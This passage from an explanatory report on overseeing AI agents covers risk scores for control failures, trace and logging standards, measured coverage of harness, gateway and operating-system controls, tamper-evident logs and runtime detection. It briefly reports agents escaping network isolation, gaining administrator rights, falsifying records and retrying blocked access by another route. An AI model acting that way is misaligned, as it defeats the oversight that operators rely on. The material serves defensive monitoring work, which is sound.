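|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 0.75 seconds | 0.75 seconds |
| $K$ | 1.527 | 1.339 |
| Catastrophe probability with controls | 0.506 | 0.223 |
| Catastrophe probability at baseline | 0.77 | 0.30 |
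| Risk score | 2,563,283 | 966,412 |
| Mean score over 5,000 simulated runs | 2,553,038 | 954,231 |
| 95th percentile of those runs | 6,766,279 | 2,348,066 |

The simulation injects a failure at the start, so these probabilities apply only after a failure has entered the path. The robot's 51% chance of catastrophe in three quarters of a second is therefore not its risk in normal service. The robot's controls stop about one in three of the failures that would otherwise have ended in a collision or unsafe motion.

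The robot has a higher $K$ than the loan agent but also more than twice its chance of catastrophe. Both can be true because $K$ measures improvement over a baseline, and the robot's baseline is much worse. $K$ alone would mislead a manager deciding which system to worry about.

The loan figures are harder to accept. A 30% chance of catastrophe within 0.75 seconds implies that, even if a single step were enough, harm would follow on average about two seconds after the failure, which is faster than loan officers review refusals. Karim and colleagues describe the period as a short operational slice, not as the full period for which a bank would want assurance. That is fair, but it means a bank can learn little from the case about whether people would notice a failure.

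The horizon matters because $K$ changes with it. In the three-state example,

$$K(\tau)=\frac{(d+h)\left(1-e^{-h\tau}\right)}{h\left(1-e^{-(d+h)\tau}\right)}.$$

With $d=2$ and $h=0.5$ per hour, $K$ is 1.0002 over 0.75 seconds, 2.1 over an hour and 4.9 over an eight-hour day, and it never exceeds 5. The same control looks useless over 0.75 seconds because detection has had no time to help.

### When the control may already be dead

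$K$ also describes controls that work as the analyst assumed. If the bank's filter dies without anyone noticing, the $K$ in the bank's risk report stays where it was. We can correct for this by including the chance, $q$, that the control was already dead when the trouble started. The chance of catastrophe is then a weighted average of the figures with and without the control, and the effective ratio becomes

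$$K_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{q+\dfrac{1-q}{K}}.$$

A very good control with a $K$ of 100 has an effective $K$ of about 9 if there is a 10% chance that it isn't working, the same chance that the bank in the earlier example gave for its filter after an update. Replacing it with a control ten times stronger raises the effective $K$ to just under 10, the limit for any control with that chance of failure, because $K_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/q$. Halving the chance that the original control isn't working raises it to about 17. For an operator with strong controls, finding out whether they work is therefore more useful than strengthening them further. The same 10% chance matters less for a weak control such as the warehouse robot's, which has an effective $K$ of 1.45, compared with a $K$ of 1.53.

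### From control strength to a risk score

Karim and colleagues use $K$ to calculate a risk score for each path, with a formula they call FRIESA-K:

$$\mathcal{R}=\frac{F\,R_i\,E\,S\,A}{K}.$$

$F$ is the frequency of the threat, $R_i$ is how easily the threat can reach the path, $E$ is how feasible the attack is, $S$ is the severity of the final consequence, and $A$ is the amplification, or how widely the damage spreads. These letters do not refer to the seven layers. Anything that makes an attack more likely or its consequences worse goes in the numerator, and anything that makes an attack harder or recovery faster goes into $K$. To prevent double counting, each factor follows this rule, and $S$ covers only the consequence at the end of the path, not the disturbances along it.

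The inputs are assumed values, not measurements. The robot has a severity of 1.8 million and an amplification of 1.65, against 0.9 million and 1.25 for the loan agent, so the product of the two is 2.64 times as large for the robot. The robot's final score is 2.65 times as large. Nearly the whole gap between the scores therefore comes from the assumed severity and amplification, because the other inputs almost cancel out. The paper cautions that its scores are for comparison only and do not correspond to money or physical damage.

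The 5,000 simulated runs do not change this. Each run draws random waiting times and next states from the chain's rates, and the uncertain inputs vary across runs. In both cases the 95th percentile is about two and a half times the central score, but this wide spread reflects how uncertain the analysts chose to make their inputs. The runs did not involve actual robots or loan agents. The paper also proves that any valid path with values for all the terms yields a well-defined score, which means the score can be calculated but does not show that it is accurate.

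Another problem with dividing by $K$ is that it removes the actual chance of catastrophe from the score. Suppose controls reduce one agent's chance of catastrophe from 75% to 50%, and another's from 0.75% to 0.5%. Both agents have a $K$ of 1.5, so they get the same score unless the analyst enters the hundredfold difference by hand through the frequency, reachability or feasibility terms.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, which is a framework for estimating AI risk continually after release, use a more conventional definition. For them risk is the expected loss,

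$$R=\sum_{\omega} L(\omega)\,p(\omega),$$

where $\omega$ is a possible outcome, $L(\omega)$ the harm it does and $p(\omega)$ its probability. If a catastrophe costs $1 million, the two agents above have expected losses of $500,000 and $5,000. Those figures mean something to a board deciding where to spend money, though someone still has to supply the probabilities.

### Adding a penalty for unseen time

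$K$ is about catastrophe, so a system can score well on it while spending long periods in a bad state that nobody can observe. Karim and colleagues account for this separately with the governance-observability penalty,

$$R_{\text{gov}}=\int_0^{\tau}\sum_{s\in W}p_{(s,\text{unobserved})}(t)\,dt,$$

where $W$ is the set of states that are degraded but not yet catastrophic. At each moment, the sum is the probability that the system is in one of those states and unobserved. Adding up these probabilities over the horizon gives the expected unseen time. In the three-state example with no time limit, it is the $1/(d+h)$ worked out above. The reported score is then

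$$R_{\text{res}}=\mathcal{R}+w_{\text{gov}}R_{\text{gov}},$$

with the weight $w_{\text{gov}}$ chosen according to how much the organisation cares about governance. The paper uses 0.35 for the robot and 0.90 for the loan agent.

Unless the code rescales it, this penalty is far too small to matter in either case. A system can go unseen for at most the whole horizon, so the penalty can't exceed the weight times the horizon. For the loan agent, the maximum is $0.90\times0.75=0.675$, on a score of 966,412. An agent that was degraded and invisible for the entire period would therefore raise the reported score by less than one point. The paper acknowledges that the penalty is negligible at 0.75 seconds and that the loan case only demonstrates the mechanism. When the analysts weakened governance detection, the reported scores hardly changed.

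The paper also claims that the penalty becomes substantial over longer periods. Its example is a 12-hour hospital shift after surgery, with a weight of 0.85, where it reports that unseen time dominates the score but gives no figures. The penalty could reach at most $0.85\times43{,}200=36{,}720$, if the system were certain to be degraded and unobserved for all 43,200 seconds. It could be the larger part of the total only if the ordinary risk score were below that maximum, and the loan agent's score is 26 times that maximum.

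Severity values may be much lower in the hospital case, and the claim could then hold. But the ordinary score might also grow with the length of the shift. Karim and colleagues tie $F$ to the pressure of threats over the horizon, and a 12-hour shift is 57,600 times as long as 0.75 seconds. If $F$ counts the threats expected in the period and rises in proportion to its length, lengthening the shift alone would never make the penalty as large as the ordinary score.

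Rescaling the unseen time could make the claim hold. Both published cases ran with a setting named normalize_gov switched on, but the paper does not define it. If the setting divides the unseen time by the horizon, the result is a share between 0 and 1, and the penalty would be negligible beside scores of this size however long the shift lasted. If it multiplies the unseen time by something as large as the severity values, the penalty could easily dominate over 12 hours. That would be mainly because of the multiplier, and the paper would need to justify its size.

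The weight has a similar problem because it must convert seconds into points on the risk score. For the loan agent, a weight of 0.90 makes an hour of unseen degradation worth 3,240 points, about a third of one percent of the score. A bank that considered an unseen hour as serious as all the ordinary risk on this path would need a weight of about 268. If its analysts then measured time in hours without changing the weight, the penalty would shrink by a factor of 3,600. A weight between 0 and 1 therefore cannot express the bank's priorities until somebody decides how many points an unseen hour is worth.

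### Unseen time can fall when danger rises

Unseen time is easier to understand when reported on its own, in minutes or hours. It can still mislead, because an unseen failure can end in either detection or harm. Here is the three-state example again, with a third row in which harm comes ten times faster and detection is as good as in the first.

| Detection rate $d$ (per hour) | Harm rate $h$ (per hour) | Detection comes first | Harm comes first | Mean unseen time |
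|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 24 minutes |
| 1/24 | 0.5 | 8% | 92% | 1 hour 51 minutes |
| 2 | 5 | 29% | 71% | 9 minutes |

When $h$ rises from 0.5 to 5, the mean unseen time falls from 24 minutes to 9, but the chance of harm rises from 20% to 71%. The unseen periods are shorter only because customers are harmed sooner. A board that saw only the mean unseen time would think the operations team had improved.

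In this small example the two quantities have an exact relationship. Over any horizon,

$$P_F=h\times R_{\text{gov}},$$

because harm can come only from the unseen state and arrives there at rate $h$. Nine minutes is about a seventh of an hour, and five times a seventh is 71%. So a fall in unseen time is good news only if $h$ has not risen, and anyone who knows both the unseen time and the chance of catastrophe can work out whether it has. In the full chain the relationship is looser, since harm can also come from states that people are watching, as it did during the compliance officer's 20 minutes.

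### Why the paper keeps the two measures apart

Karim and colleagues argue that ordinary risk scores fail to separate an improvement in safety from a loss of assurance, where assurance is the ability to show afterwards what the system did and why. In their loan case, guardrails on the agent's tools may reduce the chance of catastrophe while the agent's records stay poor. If governance were one more factor inside $K$, a strong guardrail could hide the poor records.

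A small extension of the filter example supports them. Suppose the bank adds an automatic fallback, so that when the main filter fails, the harness switches to a cruder one at a rate of 2 an hour. No harm can occur while the cruder filter runs, but the harness does not notify anyone, and people still detect failures only once a day on average. The chance of harm falls from 92% to 20%, which is a $K$ of about 4.7. The expected unseen time rises from under 2 hours to about 19, because after most failures the bank now runs on the cruder filter until somebody detects the failure.

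The bank is much safer than before and should keep the fallback. But for most of a day, without knowing it, the bank is one more failure away from having no filter at all. Reporting only one measure would hide either the clear improvement in $K$ or the serious increase in unseen time. Reporting both shows the bank that it should add an alert to the fallback. This assumes that a contained failure counts as degraded, which the paper leaves open because it never lists the states in $W$.

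The paper's loan case does not fully separate catastrophe from unseen time, because the catastrophe includes loss of assurance and of the ability to audit. Poor records could therefore count against the bank twice, once as a catastrophe and again as unseen time before it.

The paper's comparison of weakened controls also shows that detection matters even without the penalty. For the loan agent, weakening ordinary detection raised the risk score more than weakening response or recovery did. For the robot, weakening response and weakening detection raised the score most. These results depend on the model's assumed rates, but they make sense because operators can't respond to a failure they haven't detected.

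### What an operator would have to measure

Karim and colleagues call their work a demonstration, not "a universally calibrated estimator". They plan to replace expert-assigned values with measurements from real deployments in future work. They acknowledge that their five threat factors may be correlated, although the model treats them as independent. They also acknowledge that the method covers one path at a time, which does not suit several agents with overlapping controls. Because of this last limit, the method would not apply straightforwardly to the Hugging Face break-in, where agents shared what they found.

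An operator could estimate the two rates in the small example from its own history. It would need to know when each control failure began and ended, and whether detection or harm ended it. If $T$ is the total unseen time across all failures, then $d$ is the number of detections divided by $T$, and $h$ is the number of harms divided by $T$. Suppose the bank's filter has failed ten times, for a total of 20 unseen hours. The bank caught eight of the failures, and the other two each harmed a customer. Its estimates are $d=0.4$ and $h=0.1$ per hour.

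Even with ten failures, which is a lot for one filter, the estimate of $h$ is poor. With only two harmful events, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.36 an hour. With no harmful events in the same 20 hours, the bank could conclude only that $h$ is probably below 0.15. Like the public record, the bank's history also leaves out failures that nobody found, so its estimate of $d$ would tend to be too high.

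The baseline in $K$ is harder still to estimate, because the bank cannot remove its controls and run the agent on real applicants to count catastrophes. It could run the agent without controls on invented loan files in a test environment, but the agent may behave differently there. If the difference were as large as the hundredfold difference OpenAI found between harnesses, combining a baseline from one setup with a controlled figure from another could make $K$ a hundred times too high or too low.

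The operator also has to decide who must be able to see a state for it to count as observable, because the model's single label doesn't distinguish between observers. For OpenAI's first loss of network isolation, the unseen time was close to zero if the internal team's sighting in May counts, and 54 days if the observer has to be someone who acts on what they see. Both figures fit the model's definition, so an operator that wants a low one will be tempted to count the May sighting.

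Even with good rates, the operator would know only averages, not which state its system is in today. Banerjee and Raju treat the risk states as hidden and estimate them from what can be observed. Their framework predicts the next interaction between an AI system and its surroundings, measures how far the real one differs, and uses the difference to update its estimates of the risk from the system's data, hardware and model. They do not claim that behaviour alone can uniquely identify the source of a risk.

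The method also would not help if the letter filter failed during a month when every letter was proper, since there would be no surprise to learn from. To measure $d$ for such a failure, the bank would have to deliberately disable the filter in a setting where no letter can reach a customer, and time how long its staff take to notice.

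## What the records capture and which actions the controls check

Staff can notice a disabled filter only if something they can see changes, which depends on where the bank makes its records. The harness and the operating system can each log the same letter, but the two logs can have almost no information in common. Some of an agent's actions appear in only one log.

### One letter, recorded three times

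Suppose the loan agent needs a missing pay slip from applicant 5531. The model writes a request to use the letter tool, giving the applicant's number and the text of the letter. The harness checks the agent's permissions, runs the letter filter and sends the request through a gateway, a program that checks traffic between the harness and its tools against a policy. The request then reaches a tool server, the program that prints and posts the bank's mail. The operating system of the agent's machine starts the programs, opens the files and makes the network connections these steps require.

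| Point | What it can record about the letter | What it cannot record |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Tool name, applicant number, full text, step in the session | Actions that don't reach the harness's checks |
| Gateway | Tool name, applicant number, full text, technical data sent with the request | Earlier steps in the session, and anything that doesn't pass through the gateway |
| Operating system | Which program contacted the mail server, when, and which program had started it | The text, the tool and the session |

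Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) describe this as a trade-off in *guardscope*. A compliance officer could see from the harness's log that the letter quotes another applicant's income, but the operating system's log would show her only that the harness contacted the mail server at 14:02, which it does all day. However, the harness logs only what reaches it, while the operating system is involved in nearly everything the agent's programs do. The operating system's log also mixes the agent's activity with that of unrelated programs. An analyst has to match an entry in it with a record from the harness or the gateway to connect that entry to a particular letter.

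### What a trace should contain

A trace consists of spans, each a timed record of one operation. The loan agent's work on one application would be recorded as a long span containing a shorter span for each model call and tool use. OpenTelemetry publishes conventions for naming the fields in these spans, so engineers can search records from different products together.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* describes a tool call by the kind of operation, the tool's name, type and description, an identifier for the call, and any error. The fields for the call's arguments and result are off unless the developer turns them on. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds the agent's identifier, name and version, and an identifier for the conversation. It also has separate fields for the model the agent requested and the model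 that answered. The bank should record both models, because a filter tested with one model may be inadequate for its successor.

None of the eight tool-call fields records whether a control examined the call. To record what its filter did, the bank would have to add the filter's verdict, the version of its rules and the time of the check. It could perhaps use the conventions' evaluation event, a record that *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) describes as a standard place for a score, a label and an explanation. Another program has to produce the verdict, because OpenTelemetry does not.

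The conventions are still changing. In June 2026 OpenTelemetry moved them out of its main collection, and a notice on the old page, *Moved*, directs readers to a separate repository. Wang, who writes for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, found that by 21 August the new repository had no official release and still labelled the conventions "Development". Version 1.41 was the last to include them in the main collection, and Greptime (2026), a database company that keeps a version history, lists changes in each version from 1.37 to 1.41.

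These changes can hide a control failure. Version 1.37 replaced the field gen_ai.system, which identified the AI provider, with gen_ai.provider.name. Suppose the bank has an alert that counts failed calls by provider using the old name. After an upgrade, the alert matches no records and does not fire, although the agent and its telemetry are both running. OpenTelemetry tries to prevent this by telling the makers of existing tools not to switch versions by default. As a result, two agents in the same bank may use different names for the same field for years.

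In *MI9*, Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), who mostly work in model risk management at the bank Barclays, propose a trace designed for governance. They argue that most violations by agents begin in steps that ordinary monitoring leaves out, such as a change of goal. MI9 therefore records three kinds of event. Cognitive events include setting a goal, starting a plan and reading from memory. Action events include using a tool or requesting access. Coordination events include starting a sub-agent, messaging another agent and referring a decision to a person. Every event carries the agent's identity, its risk tier and the policy that applies to it.

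The risk tier comes from twelve scores between 0 and 3, four each for the agent's autonomy, adaptability and continuity from one session to the next. The published formula for the Agency-Risk Index (ARI) amounts to dividing the total by 36:

$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{\text{total score}}{36}.$$

Agents in higher tiers get more monitoring. A loan agent with 18 points would score 0.50 and fall in the second of four tiers, and one more point would put it in the third. The index measures an agent's independence rather than the damage it could do. MI9 uses money at risk and legal exposure only later, to determine how to contain an agent, so a simple agent with access to large payments might start with little monitoring.

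In a test on 1,033 invented scenarios, MI9 detected 99.8% of violations. OpenTelemetry with a policy engine detected 94.0%, and a commercial tracing product with the same engine detected 68.5%. This is weak evidence for a bank, because a language model wrote the scenarios and the logs, and another instance of a language model scored the results. The traces also followed MI9's own event scheme, so they recorded every change of goal. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the framework needs validation in live systems and that coverage depends on the harness. Some harnesses let developers record each step the agent takes, but others expose little beyond its actions.

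Another weakness of cognitive events is that they record the goal and plan that the agent's software reports, which may differ from what the model is doing. If an agent recorded a questionable step under its earlier goal, the trace would look normal. Action events are harder to fake because other machines can also record them.

### Agents acting for people and for other agents

Suppose a loan officer starts the agent, the agent starts a sub-agent to check the applicant's income, and the sub-agent queries an agent at a credit bureau. OpenTelemetry's identifiers would show which software ran, but according to TinyFish, a company that has examined the conventions from an auditor's point of view, they would not show who authorised it or under what limits. If the sub-agent then opened a file it had no reason to read, the bank would know which version of the sub-agent did it but not whether anyone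 had given it permission.

MI9 would also record the chain of delegation. The record would show that the loan officer authorised the agent, that the agent gave the sub-agent permission to read income records but not to change them, and when that permission expires. The system checks each transfer against a table of who may delegate what, so it can distinguish a permission that someone granted from one that the agent acquired as its task changed. The table is itself a control, so someone has to keep it up to date.

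Organisations usually link their records through an identifier sent with each request, so the bank and the bureau can attach their own spans to the same trace. Version 1.39 of the OpenTelemetry conventions added fields for both the client and the server in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. OpenTelemetry also distinguishes agents that run inside the calling program from agents that run as a remote service.

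The identifier does not give the bank access to the bureau's records. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) uses the example of a bank taking on new clients, and notes that the relevant data is spread across parties who do not share it. The paper calls for a shared trace format, which would help, but the bureau would still have to agree to hand over its traces. Without those traces, the bank has only its own, which shows a question, an answer and the time between them, and would look the same if the bureau's controls had failed. A contract that gives the bank access to the matching spans after an incident would be more useful than another field.

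### How many actions the controls examined

An operator cannot tell from a trace format, however good, how many of the agent's actions the trace includes or how many the controls examine. Toyoda and colleagues built a testing program, guardscope, to measure the controls' coverage. They listed 15 types of route by which an agent's decision can take effect, and eight placements for controls. One placement has no control, three use a gateway, three put checks inside the harness (one of these also adds a gateway), and one puts the control in the operating system.

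Toyoda and colleagues first worked out on paper which routes each placement should cover. The simplest gateway arrangement covers 1 of the 15 routes, and the harness's own permission checks cover 5. A control in the operating system could cover 13, and possibly one more depending on how the operator sets it up. Five of the 15 routes are out of reach for every placement above the operating system, so combining those placements would still leave the five uncovered. Most of the existing products they classified use the placements with narrower coverage.

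An AI agent may act differently each time, so guardscope replays a fixed workload of 15 actions through a real harness with no AI model involved. It sets up one placement, confirms that the control responds, runs the workload, and collects the control's records. An independent sensor in the operating system records what happened. The testing program controls this sensor, the components under test cannot change it, and every run must include a report on the sensor's health. Each action gets one of three main outcomes: the control examined it, it bypassed the control, or something other than the control's policy, such as a network block, prevented the action.

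The harness checks alone examined 7 of the 15 actions. Adding a gateway provided more detail about some of those 7 but didn't cover any other actions. The operating-system control, a research system called ActPlane, also examined 7 of the 15, allowing 6 and blocking 1.

All of ActPlane's seven were among the eight that the harness and gateway had missed. Since the two sets do not overlap, the combined total would be

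$$7+7-0=14 \text{ of } 15.$$

This is an inference, because Toyoda and colleagues never ran the two controls together. They might interfere with each other, and one could block an action before it reached the other. The figure of 14 also includes no overlap, so each action gets only one check. If either control failed silently, coverage would drop to 7, and the actions it used to examine would go unchecked.

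ActPlane's result is well below what its placement allows in theory, even though the two figures count different things (13 types of route and 7 individual actions). A control in the operating system examines only the events its developers have connected it to, and ActPlane's developers had left some events unconnected. ActPlane also failed to load on the other versions of the operating system that the testers tried, so a routine update could leave an operator without such a control. A vendor's description of where its product sits does not establish coverage, but vendors can use guardscope to publish a measured figure.

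The measured share also depends on the workload. Suppose the loan agent takes 1,000 actions in a day, and 990 are of the kinds that the harness and gateway examine. Their coverage would be 99% instead of 47%. ActPlane's would be about 0.9%, assuming it again catches seven in eight of the rest. Neither figure measures how well the bank is protected, because the ten remaining actions might be the most dangerous. The bank would do better to report coverage separately for each kind of action, along with the worst consequences that kind could have.

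The 15 actions in the test also exercised only four of the 15 types of route, so the rest of the analysis is not based on measurement. The researchers drew up the list of routes in discussions with two AI models, and it may be incomplete. The test replayed fixed actions, so it could not capture how an agent reacts to being blocked, which mattered at OpenAI on 9 July. However, the counts were identical with a second harness in the one placement the researchers tried, and across two types of processor in five placements.

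### Checking a control's log against another record

Guardscope treats each entry in a control's log as a claim, and compares it with the sensor's record before deciding what happened. No component under test reports its own outcome. The same comparison would work for a bank:

| Control's log | Operating system's record | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Action took place | The control examined it and let it through |
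| Blocked | No sign of the action | The block worked |
| Blocked | Action took place | The block failed |
| No entry | Action took place | The action bypassed the control, or the log lost the entry |
| No entry | No sign of the action | Nothing happened, something else stopped it, or both records have a gap |

A dashboard built only from the control's log would show the second and third rows as the same event and show nothing for the fourth, which an operator most needs to see. An independent record is therefore useful even if nobody has tampered with anything, because a filter can log a block after the harness has already sent the letter.

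To match entries for the comparison, Guardscope attaches an identifier to each request, and the control has to copy it into its log. The control cannot look the identifier up in its settings, so a made-up entry would be noticeable. Guardscope uses the target to match actions that the control never handled. It knows the targets because it chose the workload. A bank with live traffic has no list of targets, so it would have to match on times, programs and destinations, and some entries would remain ambiguous.

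Agreement between the two records shows only that the control examined the action. The earlier filter with an empty rules file would pass this test, because it checked every letter and let each one through. Toyoda and colleagues note that an examined action may still get the wrong decision. Someone has to look at the letters to find out whether the filter's decisions were right.

The operating-system record can fail too. The evidence of a block is that the action is missing from the record, so if the sensor has crashed, every reported block looks successful. Guardscope therefore requires the sensor's health report. Without a sensor, it still produces results but labels them self-reported and unverified. An operator's dashboard could use the same label.

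### Records that never arrive

Telemetry travels over a network and can be lost, and a lost record looks the same as an action that never took place. Even modest losses do a lot of damage to a trace. MI9 counts a violation as fully explained only if the trace includes the agent's reasoning, decision, action and outcome. If 5% of records vanish at random, all four survive with probability

$$0.95^4\approx 0.81,$$

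so nearly one explanation in five has a hole in it. Real losses are often worse than random ones, because systems tend to drop records when they are overloaded, and an agent that has gone wrong may be the cause of the overload.

Numbering the records helps the bank detect gaps. If its log server receives numbers 41, 42 and 45, two records are missing. But if the harness stops sending after 45, there is no later number to reveal the gap, so the harness should also send a short message at regular intervals to show that it is still connected. The bank can then raise an alert when the messages stop. These messages would not have revealed Monday morning's disconnected filter, because the harness was running normally. The filter needs to send its own message, preferably with a count of letters checked that staff can compare with the number posted.

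Late records cause a different problem. MI9 holds events briefly to put them in order, and processes any that arrive later as they are. Wang and colleagues accept that it may then miss a violation, but claim that it will never report one that did not happen. This seems to conflict with their own example, in which a manager must approve a bank transfer within 60 seconds. If the manager approves in time but the record of the approval is badly delayed, the system would report a violation when the 60 seconds ran out. A bank using such a rule should expect some false alarms whenever its network is slow.

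Delay also leaves staff less time to intervene. If a harness sends its records in batches every 15 minutes, staff may learn of a failure up to 15 minutes late. OpenTelemetry recommends adjusting the batches to suit the large volume of data from AI systems. Larger batches are more efficient to handle, but an operator should consider how quickly harm could occur when choosing the size.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

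An agent with administrator rights on a machine can usually edit the logs stored there. METR found falsified records in about 7% of the transcripts from the Hugging Face episode, and OpenAI's agents had gained administrator rights on a server. The simplest defence is to send each record immediately to a separate machine, where the agent's account can add entries but cannot read, change or delete them.

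The bank can also make later changes evident with a hash chain. A hash function $H$ turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character of the text gives a completely different one. Each record $r_i$ gets a fingerprint that also depends on the one before:

$$h_i=H(h_{i-1}\,\|\,r_i),$$

where the bars mean that the two are joined end to end. If someone alters record 400 out of 1,000, the fingerprints from 400 onwards no longer fit. An intruder who controls the log could recalculate all of them, so the bank has to deposit the latest fingerprint somewhere else, for example with its auditor. If it does this every hour, an intruder can rewrite at most the last hour without leaving evidence.

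A hash chain protects a record only after the harness has written it. The chain preserves any false statement by the agent that the harness logs, and it has no gap where the harness never logged an action. Operators therefore need hash chains, but they also need to compare records from separate sources to deal with those two problems.

### Cost and privacy

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that the cost of recording every model call, reasoning step and tool use "becomes impractical" for a bank, but they give no prices. As a rough estimate, suppose the bank handles 10,000 applications a day, and the agent takes 50 steps on each. If every step adds 4,000 tokens of new text, at four bytes a token, the records come to 8 gigabytes a day, or about 2.9 terabytes a year. At an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month, storing a full year of records would cost about $60 a month.

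Logging the model's full input at every step costs far more. A model usually receives the whole conversation so far at each step, and OpenTelemetry's field for input messages holds that full history. If the bank logs the field each time, it stores the first step 50 times, the second 49 times, and so on. This raises the total from 200,000 tokens per application to 5.1 million, and the monthly bill to about $1,500. The bank can avoid this by storing each piece of text once and putting a reference to it in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends such references for live systems with large volumes or sensitive data.

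A bank could afford either bill. The objection is stronger for processing than for storage. Services that index records for quick searching charge more than plain storage services, and reading the text costs even more. METR's team spent about $400,000 in computing credits on a single incident, and the bank in this example would produce 2 billion tokens of new text every day.

Privacy is the harder problem, because a complete trace of a loan application contains the applicant's pay slips and tax return. The log becomes another copy of the bank's most sensitive data, and engineers who had no reason to see the originals can read it. OpenTelemetry therefore advises toolmakers to record instructions, inputs and outputs only if the user asks for them, but AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, records inputs and outputs by default. A bank that has not checked its settings may be storing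 all of this data, or may find after an incident that it stored almost none of it.

Without the content, the bank's trace would show that the agent posted a letter to applicant 5531 at 14:02, but not that the letter contained someone else's income, which is the kind of disclosure the filter exists to prevent. Operators have three common ways of keeping some of the content, and each loses something different.

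Sampling means keeping a fraction of the traces. Srikumar and Nguyen point to network security, where engineers learned to log perhaps one data packet in 1,000. Sampling works well for estimating how often a filter makes mistakes, but badly for finding a rare one. If the bank keeps a share $s$ of its letters and $k$ of them are improper, the chance that the sample contains at least one is

$$1-(1-s)^k.$$

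It would take 69 improper letters to make this chance better than even with a 1% sample, and 693 with a 0.1% sample.

The bank could instead keep every trace that a control has flagged. Anthropic used a similar approach to cut the computing overhead of one of its safeguards from 23% to about 1%, according to Srikumar and Nguyen. It runs a light check on all traffic and a heavier analysis only on what the light check flags. This approach uses storage efficiently as long as the flagging control works. If the bank's filter stops working, it flags nothing, and the bank discards the traces that would have shown the failure. Keeping a random sample of traces as well would guard against this.

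Tiered retention means keeping full records for a short time, or only for some agents. A 30-day limit would have hurt OpenAI's investigation. When the company recognised the agents as its own on 20 July, its records would have gone back only to 20 June, missing the message of 12 May and the first internet access on 26 May. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend tiers based on risk, so that an agent that summarises meetings gets less monitoring than one that checks loan applications. This is sensible, but it depends on guessing the risk correctly. The Meta agent whose advice exposed company data was only answering a technical question, which sounds like a low-risk task.

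Redaction means removing personal details before storage. If the bank blacks out every name and income, nobody can tell whose income a letter contained. The bank could instead replace each detail with a code that is always the same for the same customer. A letter to applicant 5531 that contained a code belonging to applicant 7209 would then stand out, without revealing either person's income. But the bank must keep the key to the codes under separate control. The program that replaces the details may also miss some in free text and, like the other controls, can stop working without anyone noticing.

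Privacy and tamper-evidence can also conflict, because deleting a customer's data from a hash chain breaks the chain. The bank can avoid this by storing the text separately and chaining only a fingerprint of each record, calculated from the text and a random number so that nobody can recover the text by guessing. When the bank deletes the text and the random number, the fingerprint remains and the chain stays intact. An auditor could then confirm that the record existed and that nobody had altered the others, but could not learn what the agent wrote.

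## Detecting trouble while the agent runs

Records of the loan agent's work help the bank on Monday morning only if a person or program compares them with an expectation of what the agent should be doing. Detection methods differ mainly in where that expectation comes from.

| What the method compares | A failure it catches | A failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| An action with a rule | The agent tries to move money, which its account forbids | The agent sends a correctly written refusal to an applicant the bank approved |
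| A sequence of actions with a forbidden pattern | The agent is refused a file and then fetches it with another tool | A harmful sequence that nobody has written down |
| Recent behaviour with a baseline | The agent starts sending four times as many letters | A single letter quotes another applicant's income |
| A whole session with the user's instructions | The agent posts a letter it was asked only to draft | The agent breaks a bank policy that the session never mentions |
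| Many agents with one another | One of 20 copies of the agent sends far more letters than the rest | An update changes all 20 copies at once |

The table lists only the agent's failures. To notice a disconnected filter, the bank also has to apply these comparisons to its controls, and doing so is sometimes easy. A rule that every posted letter must have a filter verdict would have revealed the problem at the first letter on Monday, two days before the compliance officer noticed it.

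### Rules and forbidden sequences

A rule check applies to one proposed action at a time and needs no history, so it is fast and its results are easy to explain. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) gives an example of what it misses. A company requires a second approval for transfers of $5,000 or more, and an attacker has an agent make five transfers of $4,800 to the same account within half an hour. Each transfer passes the check, although together they total $24,000.

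Marín and Chaudhary's proposed system, RiskGate, checks agents as they run by comparing their sequence of actions with a list of forbidden patterns. The first is three or more transfers to the same destination, each below the approval limit, with a total at or above it. The others are a change of account credentials combined with a transfer, steadily rising amounts to one destination, and money that travels in a circle. In the worked example, RiskGate blocks the fifth transfer, after $19,200 has been sent, even though the third completes the first pattern as written. The paper doesn't explain the delay, but it may occur because RiskGate also scores a match before blocking it.

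Chetan Arora of Monash University suggested another pattern to The Indian Express, based on the OpenAI agent that got past the controls on Australia's Medicare portal. When the portal denied the agent access by one route, it tried another, and Arora argues that monitoring should treat this as a warning sign. The bank could easily write a pattern for this, but the pattern would have to distinguish refusals from ordinary faults, or every busy file server would trigger an alarm.

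Both methods depend on someone having decided what the agent may do. Arora points out that an agent's powers can grow gradually as it gains tools, without anyone reconsidering whether those powers still suit its task. No single step in that growth breaks a rule or completes a pattern.

### Measuring drift from a baseline

In a baseline comparison, the bank records how the agent normally behaves and measures how far its recent behaviour differs. The bank does not need to foresee a particular harmful action.

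Suppose that 70% of the loan agent's tool calls normally read something, 25% write something and 5% send something. Over the last 200 calls, the mix has been 50%, 30% and 20%. A standard measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If $p(k)$ is the recent share of each kind of call and $q(k)$ its baseline share, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p(k)\ln\frac{p(k)}{q(k)}.$$

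For the loan agent, this gives

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.7}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.25}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.05}\approx-0.168+0.055+0.277=0.164.$$

The unit is the nat because the formula uses natural logarithms. RiskGate uses logarithms to base 2, which give 0.236 bits for the same change. The divergence is zero only when the two mixes are identical. Here, the fourfold rise in sending contributes most to it. Swapping $p$ and $q$ changes the result to 0.121 nats.

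If the agent uses a tool that never appeared in the baseline, $q(k)$ would be zero and the divergence infinite. RiskGate avoids this by increasing every count in the baseline. In the paper's example, 100 past operations are split 70, 20 and 10, and the resulting shares are 68.9%, 20.4% and 10.7%, which is consistent with adding one to each count.

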